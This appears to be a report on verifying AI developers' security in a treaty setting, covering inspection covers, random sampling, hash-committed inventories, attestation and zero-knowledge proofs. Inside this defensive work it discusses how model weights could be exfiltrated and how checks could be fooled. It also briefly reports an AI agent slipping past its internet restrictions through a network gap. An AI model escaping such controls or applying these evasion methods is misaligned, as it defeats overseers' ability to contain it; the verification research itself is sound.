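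The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission defended the panels, telling TerraDaily that the centrifuges at the country's pilot plant had stood behind the same ones and that inspectors had no problem with them. Critics answered that the pilot plant was small, whereas a commercial plant handles so much uranium that a diversion could go unnoticed. The US State Department rejected the comparison with Iran. In 2005, Squassoni and Fite saw no reason to doubt that Brazil would remain without nuclear weapons, and reported that IAEA officials were confident in the inspection arrangements.

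The critics were right that a measurement error matters more at a large plant, where 1 per cent of the flow may be enough for a bomb, but showing the bearings would not have made the scales more accurate. The settlement seems reasonable for checking whether uranium was going missing, because the inspectors gave up a view that would have helped little with that and received more checks where the uranium moved. It was less useful to anyone who wanted to know where Brazil had obtained the design.

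### Covers in a machine room

Physical covers would suit several things in the example AI developer's machine room, though this conclusion again comes from analysis.

| Item | What a cover protects | What the host should leave visible |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on machines | Makers and models, which help someone who wants to tamper with a delivery | A numbered sticker that matches the declaration |
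| Cable runs | Which machines connect to which | Every point where a cable enters or leaves the room |
| Diagrams on walls | The layout of the network and the building | Nothing |
| Dashboards | Alarms, current faults and staff names | The figure the inspectors came to read, such as total outgoing data |

The diagrams are the simplest case. The host can take them down without depriving inspectors of reliable evidence, since a diagram on a wall may be out of date or the host may have hung it for the visit.

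Cables resemble the pipes at Resende. Inspectors need to know how many cables leave the room and where they go, but not how 2,000 machines connect to each other. The host could cover the racks and leave the walls, floor and ceiling visible. If it kept inspectors on a walkway in the middle of the room, as the host did in 2010, they could not rule out a cable behind the last rack. Even a complete search for cables could miss a small radio transmitter.

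A sticker over the maker's label hides the supplier's identity, but the host could move stickers from well-protected machines to others before the inspectors reach the next row. The inspectors could add their own tamper-evident seals. They could also ask the host to uncover a few labels to check that the stickers match the declared serial numbers, but this would reveal the maker.

Inspectors can learn a good deal at a chemical plant by looking into a room from the doorway, but they would learn almost nothing that way at an AI developer, because a rack that stores model weights looks the same as one that runs the payroll. The host would have to show what a covered machine does by other means, such as a signed report of its software or a demonstration that it has no connection to the machines with the weights.

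Brazil's worry about the two hours would also apply. If ten employees split up the 2,000 machines and took half a minute to cover each label, they would need 100 of the 120 minutes, leaving 20 for cables and screens. The redesigned casings at Resende suggest a better approach. A developer that expected inspections could order machines with plain fronts and put its dashboards in a separate room, so that it had little left to cover when the notice came.

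### Replacing names in files

Configuration files contain most of what inspectors want to know about a developer's security, including which machines may connect, who may approve access and how much data may leave. Covering the screen would hide all of this. The host could instead give inspectors an edited copy in which codes replace machine names, network addresses and usernames. Each machine, address and user must have the same code throughout, so that inspectors can follow a connection from one line to the next.

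Editing documents before inspectors see them has modest precedents. The UK National Authority lets firms edit documents to remove confidential information unrelated to the inspection. In the 2009 exercise, the host supplied a partly blacked-out history of the bomb, with its serial number, dates and signatures. A configuration file is harder to edit because nearly every line relates to the question the inspectors came to answer.

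The following invented extract shows how the example developer might present some of its rules. M is a machine, A is a person who approves access, and FilterX is a fictional program that controls outgoing data.

```
store     machines M00001-M00040     hold the weights
serve     machines M00041-M20000     run the model
exit G1   serve to customers         limit 25 Mbit/s    FilterX 4.2
exit G2   store to backup site       limit 1 Mbit/s     FilterX 3.9
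rule 1    read store                 any two of A01-A10
rule 2    read store, emergency      A03 or A07 alone
```

Inspectors can learn from these six lines that the two exits together allow 26 megabits a second, so 2 terabytes of weights would take about seven days to leave if there are no other exits. Normal access to the stored weights requires two people, but emergency access requires only one, so the developer's claim about two-person approval is false. The lines also mention a backup site, and inspectors can check whether the host has declared it.

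A thief would learn a lot too, without a single real name:

- **Counts.** Only 40 of the 20,000 machines store the weights, so a thief can ignore most of the others when looking for the stored copy.
- **Connections.** The 40 machines have their own exit to a second site, which may have weaker guards. Someone who broke into the network could recognise these machines by that pattern, whatever their names were.
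- **Versions.** Exit G2 runs an older version of the filter. If its maker has published the flaws it repaired in later versions, the thief has a list of ways to attack it.
- **Exceptions.** Bribing or deceiving one person would be enough, and there are only two candidates.

The host could remove more detail. It could give the number of storage machines as "fewer than 100", but then inspectors couldn't check that the groups add up to the declared total. It could replace the version numbers with a statement of whether each program is up to date, but that would still reveal that G2 is behind. It could also assign new codes for each visit, which would stop inspectors from gathering information about particular people and machines over the years, but would also prevent them from checking whether A03 and A07 still had their emergency powers.

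The emergency rule can't be edited out, because it is what the inspectors came to find. Codes protect the identities of machines and people, so a spy who wants to bribe A07 still has to find out who that is, but they don't hide a weakness in the rules themselves.

Inspectors also need to know that the host changed only the names and did not, for example, delete rule 2 or write a lower limit for G1. To make such changes harder, the two sides could agree on a program that only replaces names, and the operator could run it on the real file while an inspector watches. Even then, the file might not be the one the system uses. Mykkeltveit notes that the documents about the bomb had limited value without measurements to support them, and the same would be true of this file. Inspectors could send a test file through G1 to see whether the limit holds, or ask A03 to request the weights alone.

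### Measuring around a covered system

At Resende, inspectors could measure what went in and out of the covered machines. If an AI developer covered its whole security system (the filters, the approval rules and the software that enforces them), the nearest equivalent would be to measure the volume of data leaving the site. Inspectors could do this with their own meters on every outgoing cable, without knowing how the filters worked.

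This would be good evidence about the limit on outgoing data, one of the five claims, at least for the machines that store the weights, because they have little need to send data outside.

Metering outgoing data would not work for the machines that serve customers, because the meter would show the same total whether customers received real answers or a thief received model weights disguised as answers. Inspectors at the Resende enrichment plant could tell product from waste by testing the gas, but they could not make a similar check here because encrypted answers and encrypted weights look alike.

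Inspectors might also be able to check for stolen data by comparing customers' questions with the model's answers. The host could record the questions and the answers that left the site, then rerun a sample of the questions on a machine that both sides trusted. An answer with stolen data inside it should differ from what the model produces. However, models usually generate text partly at random, so the host would also have to record the random numbers, and a thief who could choose those numbers could hide data in them. Customers would have to accept that the host was keeping their questions.

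The comparison with uranium also fails because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Chemical inspectors, like nuclear ones, check whether quantities add up. The UK National Authority describes how they compare a firm's purchases and production with its consumption, sales, waste and losses. An engineer could copy the weights onto another machine inside the site without creating a discrepancy of this kind, and the copy could leave months later on a disk without any meter registering it.

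Inspectors also learn little about the other claims by measuring outgoing traffic. A site might leak nothing for a year because its two-person rule worked, or because nobody tried to steal anything. Inspectors can weigh the product of uranium enrichment every day, but a security system mainly prevents events, which leaves little to measure. To find out whether the system works, someone has to attack it or examine how it is built, and a cover prevents that examination. A host that covered its whole security system would therefore have to allow tests from outside the cover, such as requests for the weights with only one approval.

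Covering equipment in the machine room would raise the same problem as the tools in the Norwegian exercise. The example developer's weights fit on a portable disk, so any covered cabinet in the room could hold a copy. Inspectors can seal a cabinet that contains spare parts, but technicians may need to open a cabinet at any time if it contains the filters for outgoing data.

For software, signed reports could partly take the place of a seal. The inspectors would collect a report from each covered machine on arrival and another on departure. If the two matched and the tamper-evident log showed no change in between, the inspectors could be fairly sure that the covered program had stayed the same throughout their visit, though they would still not know what it did. But security software needs frequent repairs, some of them urgent. If the developer learned of a serious flaw during the visit, it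 would have to install a new version. The inspectors would then have to repeat their tests or assume that the new version behaved like the old one.

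## Random selection of buildings, machines and accounts

Covers hide details of the machines that inspectors visit, but inspectors would still have only about two and a half minutes for each of the example developer's 20,000 machines, too little to examine them all properly. Under random selective access, inspectors choose a limited number of places to examine, and the host keeps the others closed. This takes less time and reveals less collateral information, but inspectors have to judge the closed places from the sample they examined.

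### What paragraph 48 allows

The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site allows random selection of whole buildings and of the rooms and contents of a sensitive building. The two sides can also agree to use random selection at the exits, for instance by searching one departing truck in ten.

Random selection depends on the host not knowing what the inspectors will choose. If the host has hidden something in one of 12 buildings, it can't steer the inspectors to the other 11. To be sure of passing, it would have to make all 12 compliant.

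Paragraph 48 does not specify who sets the number of buildings, so the two sides have to negotiate it, and a host will tend to offer few.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require inspectors to choose buildings at random. They can pick one because a satellite photograph shows unusual pipes on its roof, which makes sense if their intelligence is good. Without intelligence, they might choose predictably, for example by going to the largest building or the one nearest the gate.

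Letting inspectors choose where to go would also worry an AI developer, because an inspector who secretly worked for an intelligence service could pick the rooms that the service most wanted to see. A random draw would prevent this, but it would stop honest inspectors from following up a lead. As a compromise, an agreement could let inspectors choose one building and draw two others at random.

### How the IAEA draws its samples

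The IAEA (2022) explains its sampling method in its Safeguards Glossary. Inspectors divide nuclear material into groups of similar items, called strata. For each stratum, they decide how much missing material they want to be able to notice, and work out how many items someone would have to empty to obtain that much. They then calculate how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number of items in the stratum, and D is the smallest number of items that someone would have to empty. β is the risk the inspectors are willing to take that their sample will include none of the emptied items. They round n up to a whole number.

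Suppose that 100 containers hold 1 kilogram each, and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss of 10 kilograms. Someone would have to empty ten containers, so D is 10 and β is 0.1:

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 20.6

The inspectors therefore check 21 containers. The formula is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, compared it with an exact calculation for the IAEA. The exact calculation never required a larger sample, and in cases relevant to nuclear inspections its sample was smaller by at most three items.

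The IAEA commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of selecting a faulty item. Even at 20 per cent, inspectors would have an 89 per cent chance of selecting the item at least once if the fault stayed in place through ten inspections.

Someone could take 100 grams from each of the 100 containers instead of emptying ten. Every container would then be faulty, but a crude instrument might not detect the loss. The IAEA therefore sometimes divides a sample between quick measurements of many items and precise measurements of a few. Inspectors at an AI developer would have a similar problem with a machine that ran the approved software but had one dangerous setting.

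The IAEA also chooses some inspection dates at random. Its standard safeguards agreement allows it to carry out some of its routine inspections without notice. At plants that make nuclear fuel, it combines random dates with short notice. Operators there send in data on their operations almost in real time, before they know whether inspectors will come, so they can't adjust the figures to suit a visit.

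Random dates would help with security controls that a developer can switch off. If the example developer suspended its two-person rule for 30 days a year, four unannounced visits on random days would have this chance of including at least one of those days:

1 − (1 − 30/365)⁴ = 29 per cent

The tamper-evident log would be better evidence, provided that it recorded the suspension.

The IAEA sometimes inspects two facilities at the same time, so that operators can't move material between them and have it counted twice. A developer could likewise move well-protected machines between buildings to have them inspected twice, and machines are easier to move than nuclear fuel. Inspectors who had selected machines in two buildings might therefore need to enter both at once.

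### The chance of finding a fault

No agreement yet sets sample sizes for AI developers, so the following figures only illustrate how the method would work. A machine, account or building is faulty if it does not meet the developer's claim, for example because it runs unapproved software. The chance that a random sample includes at least one faulty item is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

If inspectors check n items chosen at random from a group of N, of which D are faulty, their chance of missing every fault is C(N − D, n) / C(N, n). C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n items they could draw, and C(N − D, n) is the number of those samples that contain no faulty item.

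If the sample is a small part of the group, a simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ

Suppose that 1 per cent of the example developer's machines, or 200 of the 20,000, run unapproved software. Inspectors who check 300 have a good chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 200/20,000)³⁰⁰ = 95 per cent

The same 300 checks would work almost as well at a company with 200,000 machines if 1 per cent were faulty, so a large developer would have to expose a smaller share of its machines. But if only one of the 20,000 machines is faulty, the chance of finding it is 1.5 per cent (300 ÷ 20,000).

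Applying the IAEA's formula and its three usual levels to the example developer gives these sample sizes:

| Faulty machines among 20,000 | Checks for a 20% chance | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23 | 70 | 229 |
| 20 | 222 | 682 | 2,175 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |

Samples from small groups give away more. Suppose that four of the developer's 400 accounts belong to people who have not passed a background check, and inspectors examine 100 accounts. The exact formula gives

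1 − C(396, 100) ÷ C(400, 100) = 68.5 per cent.

(The simpler formula would give 63 per cent, which is inaccurate because 100 is too large a share of 400.) The inspectors would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of missing all four accounts after checking a quarter of the accounts with access to the weights.

The odds are worse for buildings. If one of the 12 buildings contains an undeclared copy of the weights and inspectors choose 3 at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering the right one. For a 90 per cent chance, they would need to enter 11, and the host could keep only one closed.

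Choosing buildings first can also make inspectors less likely to find faulty machines. The IAEA sometimes draws samples in two stages, for example when fuel assemblies are in baskets. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might similarly choose three buildings and check 100 machines in each, to avoid entering the other nine. But if all 200 faulty machines were in one building, the chance of finding any of them could not exceed 25 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for 300 machines drawn from the whole company. A host that planned to cheat would therefore have good reason to keep its faulty machines together.

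All these figures hold only if inspectors recognise a fault whenever they check a faulty item, which depends on their test. If the test missed half the faulty machines, the chance of finding at least one of the 200 with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

### A single way out

If inspectors check 300 machines and find no faults, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the developer's machines are faulty. This is useful evidence that the developer applies a control widely, but it does not show that the weights are secure. Dozens of machines could still be faulty, and a thief may need only one of them to steal the weights.

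*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how random samples could support an agreement on AI chips. Inspectors would name some of the chip identifiers that a data centre had declared, and the operator would give them access to those chips so they could check that each one was there and that nobody had tampered with it. Baker expects random sampling to work when a violation involves many faulty items and the number of sound ones is not vastly larger, which suits his aim of detecting large numbers of missing or altered chips.

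A security review also has to find rare faults. In September 2026 the American AI company OpenAI reported that an AI agent had got past its internet restrictions through a gap in its network controls (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Random checks with even a 25 per cent chance of catching a government may deter it from cheating, but they can't deter a mistake that nobody at the company knows about.

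Sampling is more useful if a thief needs many machines. Suppose separate network equipment limits each machine to 1 gigabyte of outgoing data a day. A thief who wanted to remove 2 terabytes of weights within 30 days would have to control 67 machines, and inspectors who checked 676 machines would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 67. A thief with 300 days would need only seven machines, and inspectors would have to check 5,607 to have the same chance of finding one.

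The inspectors would also have to confirm that the equipment enforced the limit. A sample would not be enough for this, because one faulty exit could let everything out. It therefore makes sense to sample large groups of similar items and check small, critical groups in full. In the invented configuration file, only 40 of the 20,000 machines store the weights. Inspectors could check all 40 and draw the other 260 from the remaining 19,960. They would be certain to select any faulty machine among the 40, and if 200 of the rest were faulty, they would still have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one.

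The disadvantage for the host is that, on every visit, inspectors would examine the 40 machines it most wants to hide, as well as the exits and the few people who can approve access.

### Drawing a sample without the full list

Inspectors need a list to draw from, but the developer wants to hide a list of 20,000 machines and their locations. The developer could give them a list of codes instead, but it could then decide after the draw which machine each code stood for.

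Hashes, which the tamper-evident log also uses, can prevent this. The host fixes its inventory in advance without showing it, and later opens only the rows that the draw selects. The procedure could work as follows, with H as the public hash formula:

1. The host writes a row for each machine, with its code, serial number, location and function, and adds a secret random number. It calculates a hash of each row and gives the inspectors the 20,000 hashes, which take up about 640 kilobytes.
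2. The host picks another long random number, *a*, and gives the inspectors its hash.
3. The inspectors pick their own long random number, *b*, and tell the host what it is.
4. The host reveals *a*, and the inspectors check that it matches the hash from step 2.
5. Both sides calculate H(*a*, *b*) and use a formula agreed in advance to turn the result into 300 different row numbers.
6. The host opens those 300 rows. The inspectors recalculate each hash, compare it with the one they received in step 1, and check the machine.

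The host can't alter a row after step 1, because the hash would no longer match. The inspectors can't read the rows that remain closed, and the secret numbers prevent them from confirming guesses about their contents, as they do in the log.

Both sides contribute to the draw because neither can trust the other to do it alone. If only one side supplied the random number, it could try different ones until it got the draw it wanted. Inspectors could make sure the draw included a particular machine, and a host could make sure it missed all its faulty ones. With 200 faulty machines, about one draw in 20 misses them all, and a computer could find such a draw in a fraction of a second. If the two sides combine their numbers, the draw is random as long as one of them has chosen honestly.

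A dishonest host could still interrupt the procedure after step 3, when it knows both numbers and can see which machines they select but the inspectors cannot. If it dislikes the result, it might claim that a computer has failed and ask to start again. Allowing one restart without penalty would raise its chance of escaping detection from about 5 to about 10 per cent. An agreement should therefore treat a failure to reveal *a* as a failed inspection.

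The host could also repair the chosen machines before inspectors reached them. At the rate in the earlier example, 167 machines an hour, it could install approved software on all 300 in less than two hours. Inspectors should therefore draw a few machines at a time and check them before drawing more. The log would also show whether anyone had changed a machine after the draw.

Finally, the host might say that a chosen machine was away for repair. Baker foresees a similar excuse at chip storage sites, where an operator could claim to have just shipped the chips that inspectors asked to see. He suggests requiring these sites to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them. At an AI developer, inspectors could ask to see the broken machine, or count it as failing the inspection if the host could not produce it.

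### Machines missing from the inventory

The procedure shows that the host has not changed its inventory since it sent the hashes, but not that the inventory is complete. If the host leaves out 200 badly protected machines, no draw can select them. Inspectors could open all 20,000 rows, find every listed machine properly protected, and still not learn about the other 200.

Remote checks have the same weakness. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If the auditor draws chips from the host's own list, an unlisted chip never receives a challenge.

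Inspectors therefore need a count that does not come from the host's inventory. The most direct method is to count the machines in the rooms. Baker includes this in his inspections, along with checks of some identifiers. Inspectors could also choose random places on the floor and have the host open the inventory row for the machine at each one. If no row existed, they would have found an unlisted machine. Suppose 200 unlisted machines stand among the 20,000 listed ones. Choosing 300 machines by position would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 200, whereas drawing 300 from the list would give them no chance.

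Random selection only works in rooms that inspectors can enter. To find concealed rooms, Baker proposes comparing the building with its declared design and watching for construction, including by satellite. He also proposes that inspectors watch the exits of rooms during a visit so that the host can't move chips from an unsearched room into one that has already been searched.

Purchase records could reveal machines at undeclared addresses. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identifier, followed by random audits. If the registry showed that the example developer had bought chips for 20,500 machines, the developer would have to account for the 500 that were not in its inventory. The registry would miss smuggled chips and ordinary computers, which can store or copy weights even if they are too slow to run the model well.

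Electricity use would provide a rougher check. If each machine used 10 kilowatts, all 20,000 would use 200 megawatts. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 2 megawatts, as much as 200 machines use. Inspectors might therefore notice a secret data centre, but not a single unprotected server.

A list of machines can also be wrong even when its total matches the inspectors' count. A host that knew the inspectors would count 20,000 machines could leave out 200 faulty ones and list 200 good ones twice. A sample of 300 rows would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including both entries for any of the duplicated machines. Inspectors who chose machines by their position on the floor would be more likely to notice the problem, because the 200 faulty machines would be missing from the list.

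Inspectors could use the log as an independent check on accounts. They could draw random uses of the weights from it and ask the host to open the inventory row of the account responsible for each. An account that had used the weights but had no row would be undeclared. Like the other checks, this would miss an account that nobody had used yet, including one that a thief had created for later use.

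### What repeated visits reveal

Each new draw exposes some machines that inspectors have not seen before. If they draw 300 of the 20,000 machines independently on every visit, the share they have seen at least once after *v* visits is, on average,

1 − (1 − 300/20,000)ᵛ

which is about 6 per cent after four visits and 26 per cent after 20. With a visit every three months, that would take five years. Exposure grows much faster for accounts and buildings, because the samples are larger shares of the groups:

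| Sample at each visit | Seen after 1 visit | Seen after 4 visits | Seen after 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 20,000 machines | 300 | 1,173 | 5,217 |
| 100 of 400 accounts | 100 | 273 | 399 |
| 3 of 12 buildings | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The developer will probably replace many of its machines within five years, so some of what inspectors learn about them will go out of date. It is less likely to replace all its staff. After 20 visits, inspectors would have examined nearly every account, and unless the host concealed the names, a foreign government could identify almost everyone with access to the weights.

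For a single fault that stays in place, the chance that inspectors have found it equals the average share of machines they have seen. After 20 visits, both figures are 26 per cent. A host that lets inspectors see only a small share of its machines therefore can't also claim that they would have found a single bad one.

A sample also reveals facts about machines that inspectors never see. Suppose the developer's five buildings hold 6,000, 5,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 machines. A random draw of 300 would include about 90 machines from the largest building and 30 from the smallest. If the opened rows give locations, a foreign intelligence service could estimate after one visit how many machines each building held, without satellite photographs. It could estimate how common each software version was in the same way.

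The host could hide most of the machines' locations by hashing them separately from the rest of each row. At the terminal, inspectors would collect signed software reports from all 300 machines. The host would then reveal the locations of only ten for the inspectors to visit, but the inspectors would have weaker evidence that the other 290 reports came from the right machines.

The host might also ask inspectors to return to the 300 machines they had already seen. That would stop the exposure from growing, but the host would then know which machines to keep in order and could neglect the other 19,700.

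## Tests that show only a pass or a fail

Random selection limits how many of a developer's machines the inspectors examine, but a full check of even one machine could reveal its software, settings and connections. The developer can keep these hidden if an instrument or a program checks the machine and shows the inspectors only whether it passed. The OPCW adopted this approach for chemical samples, and nuclear researchers have built devices that would do the same for warheads.

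### Chemical samples

A sample from a chemical plant contains traces of whatever the plant makes, so a full analysis could help a competitor copy a new pesticide. Paragraph 48(e) of Part X therefore lets the host restrict the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals on the Convention's three lists, called schedules, or substances those chemicals break down into.

The inspectors bring an instrument that separates the compounds in a sample, breaks each one into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. The pattern of masses, or spectrum, is characteristic of the compound, and software looks for a match in a library of known spectra. Tucker describes how, in 2002, the OPCW required "blinding" software that limited what inspectors could see. It had five levels, each hiding more of the results than the one before. At the fifth level, the screen showed only a yes or a no for whether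 the sample contained a chemical from Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin, without identifying the chemical.

This protection made sampling much less useful. Analysts could not tell whether a yes meant an exact or a partial match with the library's spectrum, or whether a no meant a clean sample or a broken instrument. The software also ignored chemicals outside the schedules, so a state could avoid detection by making a new agent. Inspectors who suspected this would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory.

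The two sides negotiated the level of blinding, and the team could not easily change it afterwards on the same instrument, so it would have needed a second instrument to examine a suspicious result more closely. The OPCW estimated that inspectors could collect and analyse at most about seven samples on site during a challenge inspection, so the team also had few tests to spare.

As an alternative to blinding, Tucker recommends that inspectors offer to do every analysis in front of the host. The host could then see that the inspectors ran no extra tests, but they could still remember the spectra.

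Inspectors can partly guard against a broken instrument by testing two samples of their own, one with a listed chemical and one without. If the screen shows yes for the first and no for the second, the instrument is probably working. No similar check works for new agents, because a yes-or-no test finds only what its designers thought to look for.

### The red and green light

Nuclear disarmament inspectors have to accept limited results for legal reasons as well. Norway and the United Kingdom explain that giving inspectors unrestricted access to a warhead would breach both sides' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop knowledge of nuclear weapons from spreading. In 2007 the two countries began developing an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only a pass or a fail. Each country built a prototype from a joint design, and both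 prototypes were used in the 2009 exercise at the mock weapons laboratory.

The device had a germanium detector, which recorded the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container. Every radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the record showed which isotopes were inside. If the container held a real warhead, the record could also reveal something about its design. An electronic unit therefore compared the energies with those of the declared material. It turned on a green light if there was enough of the material, or a red light if there was too little or none, and then deleted the data.

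The inspectors must trust that the device's green light comes from a real measurement and not from a switch the host has hidden inside. The host must trust that the device reveals nothing except the light, and that no hidden part stores or transmits the data. If either side builds the device alone, the other has good reason to reject it.

Norway and the United Kingdom tried to satisfy both by designing the device together and keeping it simple. They used ordinary commercial parts, which are easy to check for changes, and divided the device into modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the old one apart.

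If the host brings ten identical processing modules, the inspectors can choose one at random for the measurement and dismantle the other nine. A host that had rigged one module would succeed only if the inspectors chose it, a 10 per cent chance. If the host had rigged two, the inspectors would dismantle at least one of them. The method works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged module. After the measurement, they could examine every part of the device except the module that had processed the data, presumably because it might still contain secrets.

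The software tested for cobalt-60, which stood in for the plutonium. Hospitals use cobalt-60 to treat cancer, and a strong enough hospital source in the container should also have produced a green light. This is one reason the inspectors could not prove that the object was the declared bomb, even if nobody had rigged the device.

Researchers at the US national laboratories have developed a stricter test, which compares a warhead with a "golden copy", an object that the parties have already authenticated. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an experiment with measuring equipment designed for this test, which has no digital logic, firmware or programmable parts. Inspectors would no longer have to check digital hardware for hidden functions, but they would still need to know that the golden copy was genuine.

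At an AI developer, inspectors could not avoid digital equipment in this way, because the settings they want to check exist only inside computers.

### A checking program

No agreement prescribes an information barrier for AI developers, so the design below is only an illustration. Its main part is a checking program that reads a machine's security settings and compares them with the values the developer has promised.

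1. The agreement lists ten controls and the required setting for each. For example, machines that store the weights may send out at most 1 megabit a second.
2. Engineers from both sides write the checking program together, and each side reads every line.
3. Each side converts the program into machine code on its own computer. If the two results have the same hash, both sides know that the code matches the text they read.
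4. The inspectors draw 300 of the example developer's 20,000 machines at random and choose a new random number. The operator runs the program on each machine.
5. Each machine sends its ten results, with the random number and a digital signature, to a collecting computer at the site. The number stops the host from reusing old results.
6. The collecting computer checks the signatures, shows the agreed result and deletes everything else.

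The inspectors should also run the program on a few test machines that they have deliberately misconfigured. If the program fails those machines and passes correctly configured ones, it can at least distinguish the two. These test machines serve the same purpose as the known chemical samples.

A program is easier to design jointly than a gamma-ray detector because both sides can copy it exactly and detect any change by comparing hashes. But the program depends on the machine's operating system, which may have millions of lines of code that the inspectors have not read. The program gets the limit on outgoing data from the operating system, so a host could alter the operating system to always report a number that passes. This would have the same effect as a hidden switch for the green light.

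### Checking what the machine runs

Inspectors could request the signed software reports at the operator's terminal, which would help with this problem because a report from an altered operating system would not match the agreed one. This technique, known as hardware attestation, depends on the secret key that signs the report. The manufacturer puts that key in the security chip and vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

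Some processors also have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for private calculations. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, outsiders can check remotely which code runs there while the data stays private. The collecting computer could use this area to prevent the host's administrators from changing the results.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research and development before governments could depend on it. It describes the version in Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. But until this protection works across whole clusters, it is better suited to limited checks on single chips than to checks on entire training runs. That limit would matter less in a security review, because the checking program only has to compare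 a few settings, many of them on ordinary processors.

Agreeing on whose chip to trust would be harder. Chinese inspectors might have to rely on a chip with a key that an American company had put in it. The host also has the machine and could spend years trying to extract the key in private. If it succeeded, it could sign any report it liked.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding this dependence by having devices on the network cables record data, which a separate auditing environment analyses. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents the same design and explains that the auditing environment must give the verifier an accurate answer in an agreed format and reveal nothing else about the other side. The system's security comes from repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically watching the equipment.

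For example, each side could supply a computer to run the same calculation. A false pass would then require both computers to produce the same wrong answer. The inspectors' computer would have processed the host's secrets, so it would have to stay at the site afterwards, like the processing module in the UK–Norway device.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that calculate hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later ask for some of the data behind those hashes, and the host would send it to a facility that checks it without disclosing it. At an AI developer, such a facility could look for weights disguised as answers to customers without inspectors having to read the answers. But records of network traffic would not show whether every route to the weights requires two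 approvals.

Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in the data centres and another data centre, that both sides have verified, for private calculations. States that wanted inspections sooner would have to do without some of this equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification in the near future.

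### The trial at Google

In August 2026, Google and several outside organisations tried a similar method on a commercial AI model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the trial as the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions, which a developer might otherwise use to prepare its models for the test.

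MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from a safety test by MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Hardware attestation let the parties approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered a protected environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined's software managed the submission, approval and execution of the tests.

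The trial is good evidence that a developer will let outsiders test real weights if it can keep them hidden, but weaker evidence about a security review by a rival state. Google took part voluntarily, chose one of its smaller models and provided the protected environment. The evaluators also brought their own questions, so they knew that part of the data was genuine. In a security review, nearly all the data would come from the host, and the inspectors would have to confirm that the settings they were shown were the ones in use.

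### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could show that its settings follow the agreed rules without letting the inspectors' people or equipment read them.

A common illustration uses two balls. A colour-blind inspector holds them, and the host claims that they have different colours. The inspector puts both behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The host then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the host could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

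(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000.

After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives three requirements for these proofs. If a claim is true, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier (completeness). If the claim is false, a dishonest prover has at most a tiny chance of convincing the verifier (soundness). The verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true (zero knowledge). Inspectors need soundness and the host needs zero knowledge, so in principle these proofs resolve the conflict over the device with the lights.

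For a security review, the host would first give the inspectors a hash of its settings file. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) expresses this kind of claim in a form that, slightly simplified, is

there exists a *w* such that D(*x*, *w*) = 1.

Here *w* is the secret settings file, and *x* is the hash and the agreed rules, which both sides know. D is the checking program, which outputs 1 if the file matches the hash and follows the rules. The host proves that such a file exists without showing it.

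Zero-knowledge proofs usually take far more computing than the calculation they concern. That is a serious problem for a calculation with a trillion weights, but a small one for a check of ten settings. MIRI's system overview, which covers whole AI workloads, proposes using these proofs only "if and when they become viable". A simpler check might be feasible sooner. However, programmers have made mistakes when converting checks into the form these proofs need, and some of those mistakes let false claims pass.

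Even a perfect proof would apply only to the settings file. A host could write a file that no machine used, give the inspectors its hash and prove that it followed every rule. Lawfare describes privacy-preserving methods as letting one side be certain that the right code ran on the right data. But the proof alone can't show that the data is right. Attestation could show this by confirming that a machine had loaded that file, but the inspectors would then have to trust the chip again.

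Nor can a proof settle whom governments should trust to judge ambiguous evidence, as Daley points out.

### Counting what leaks

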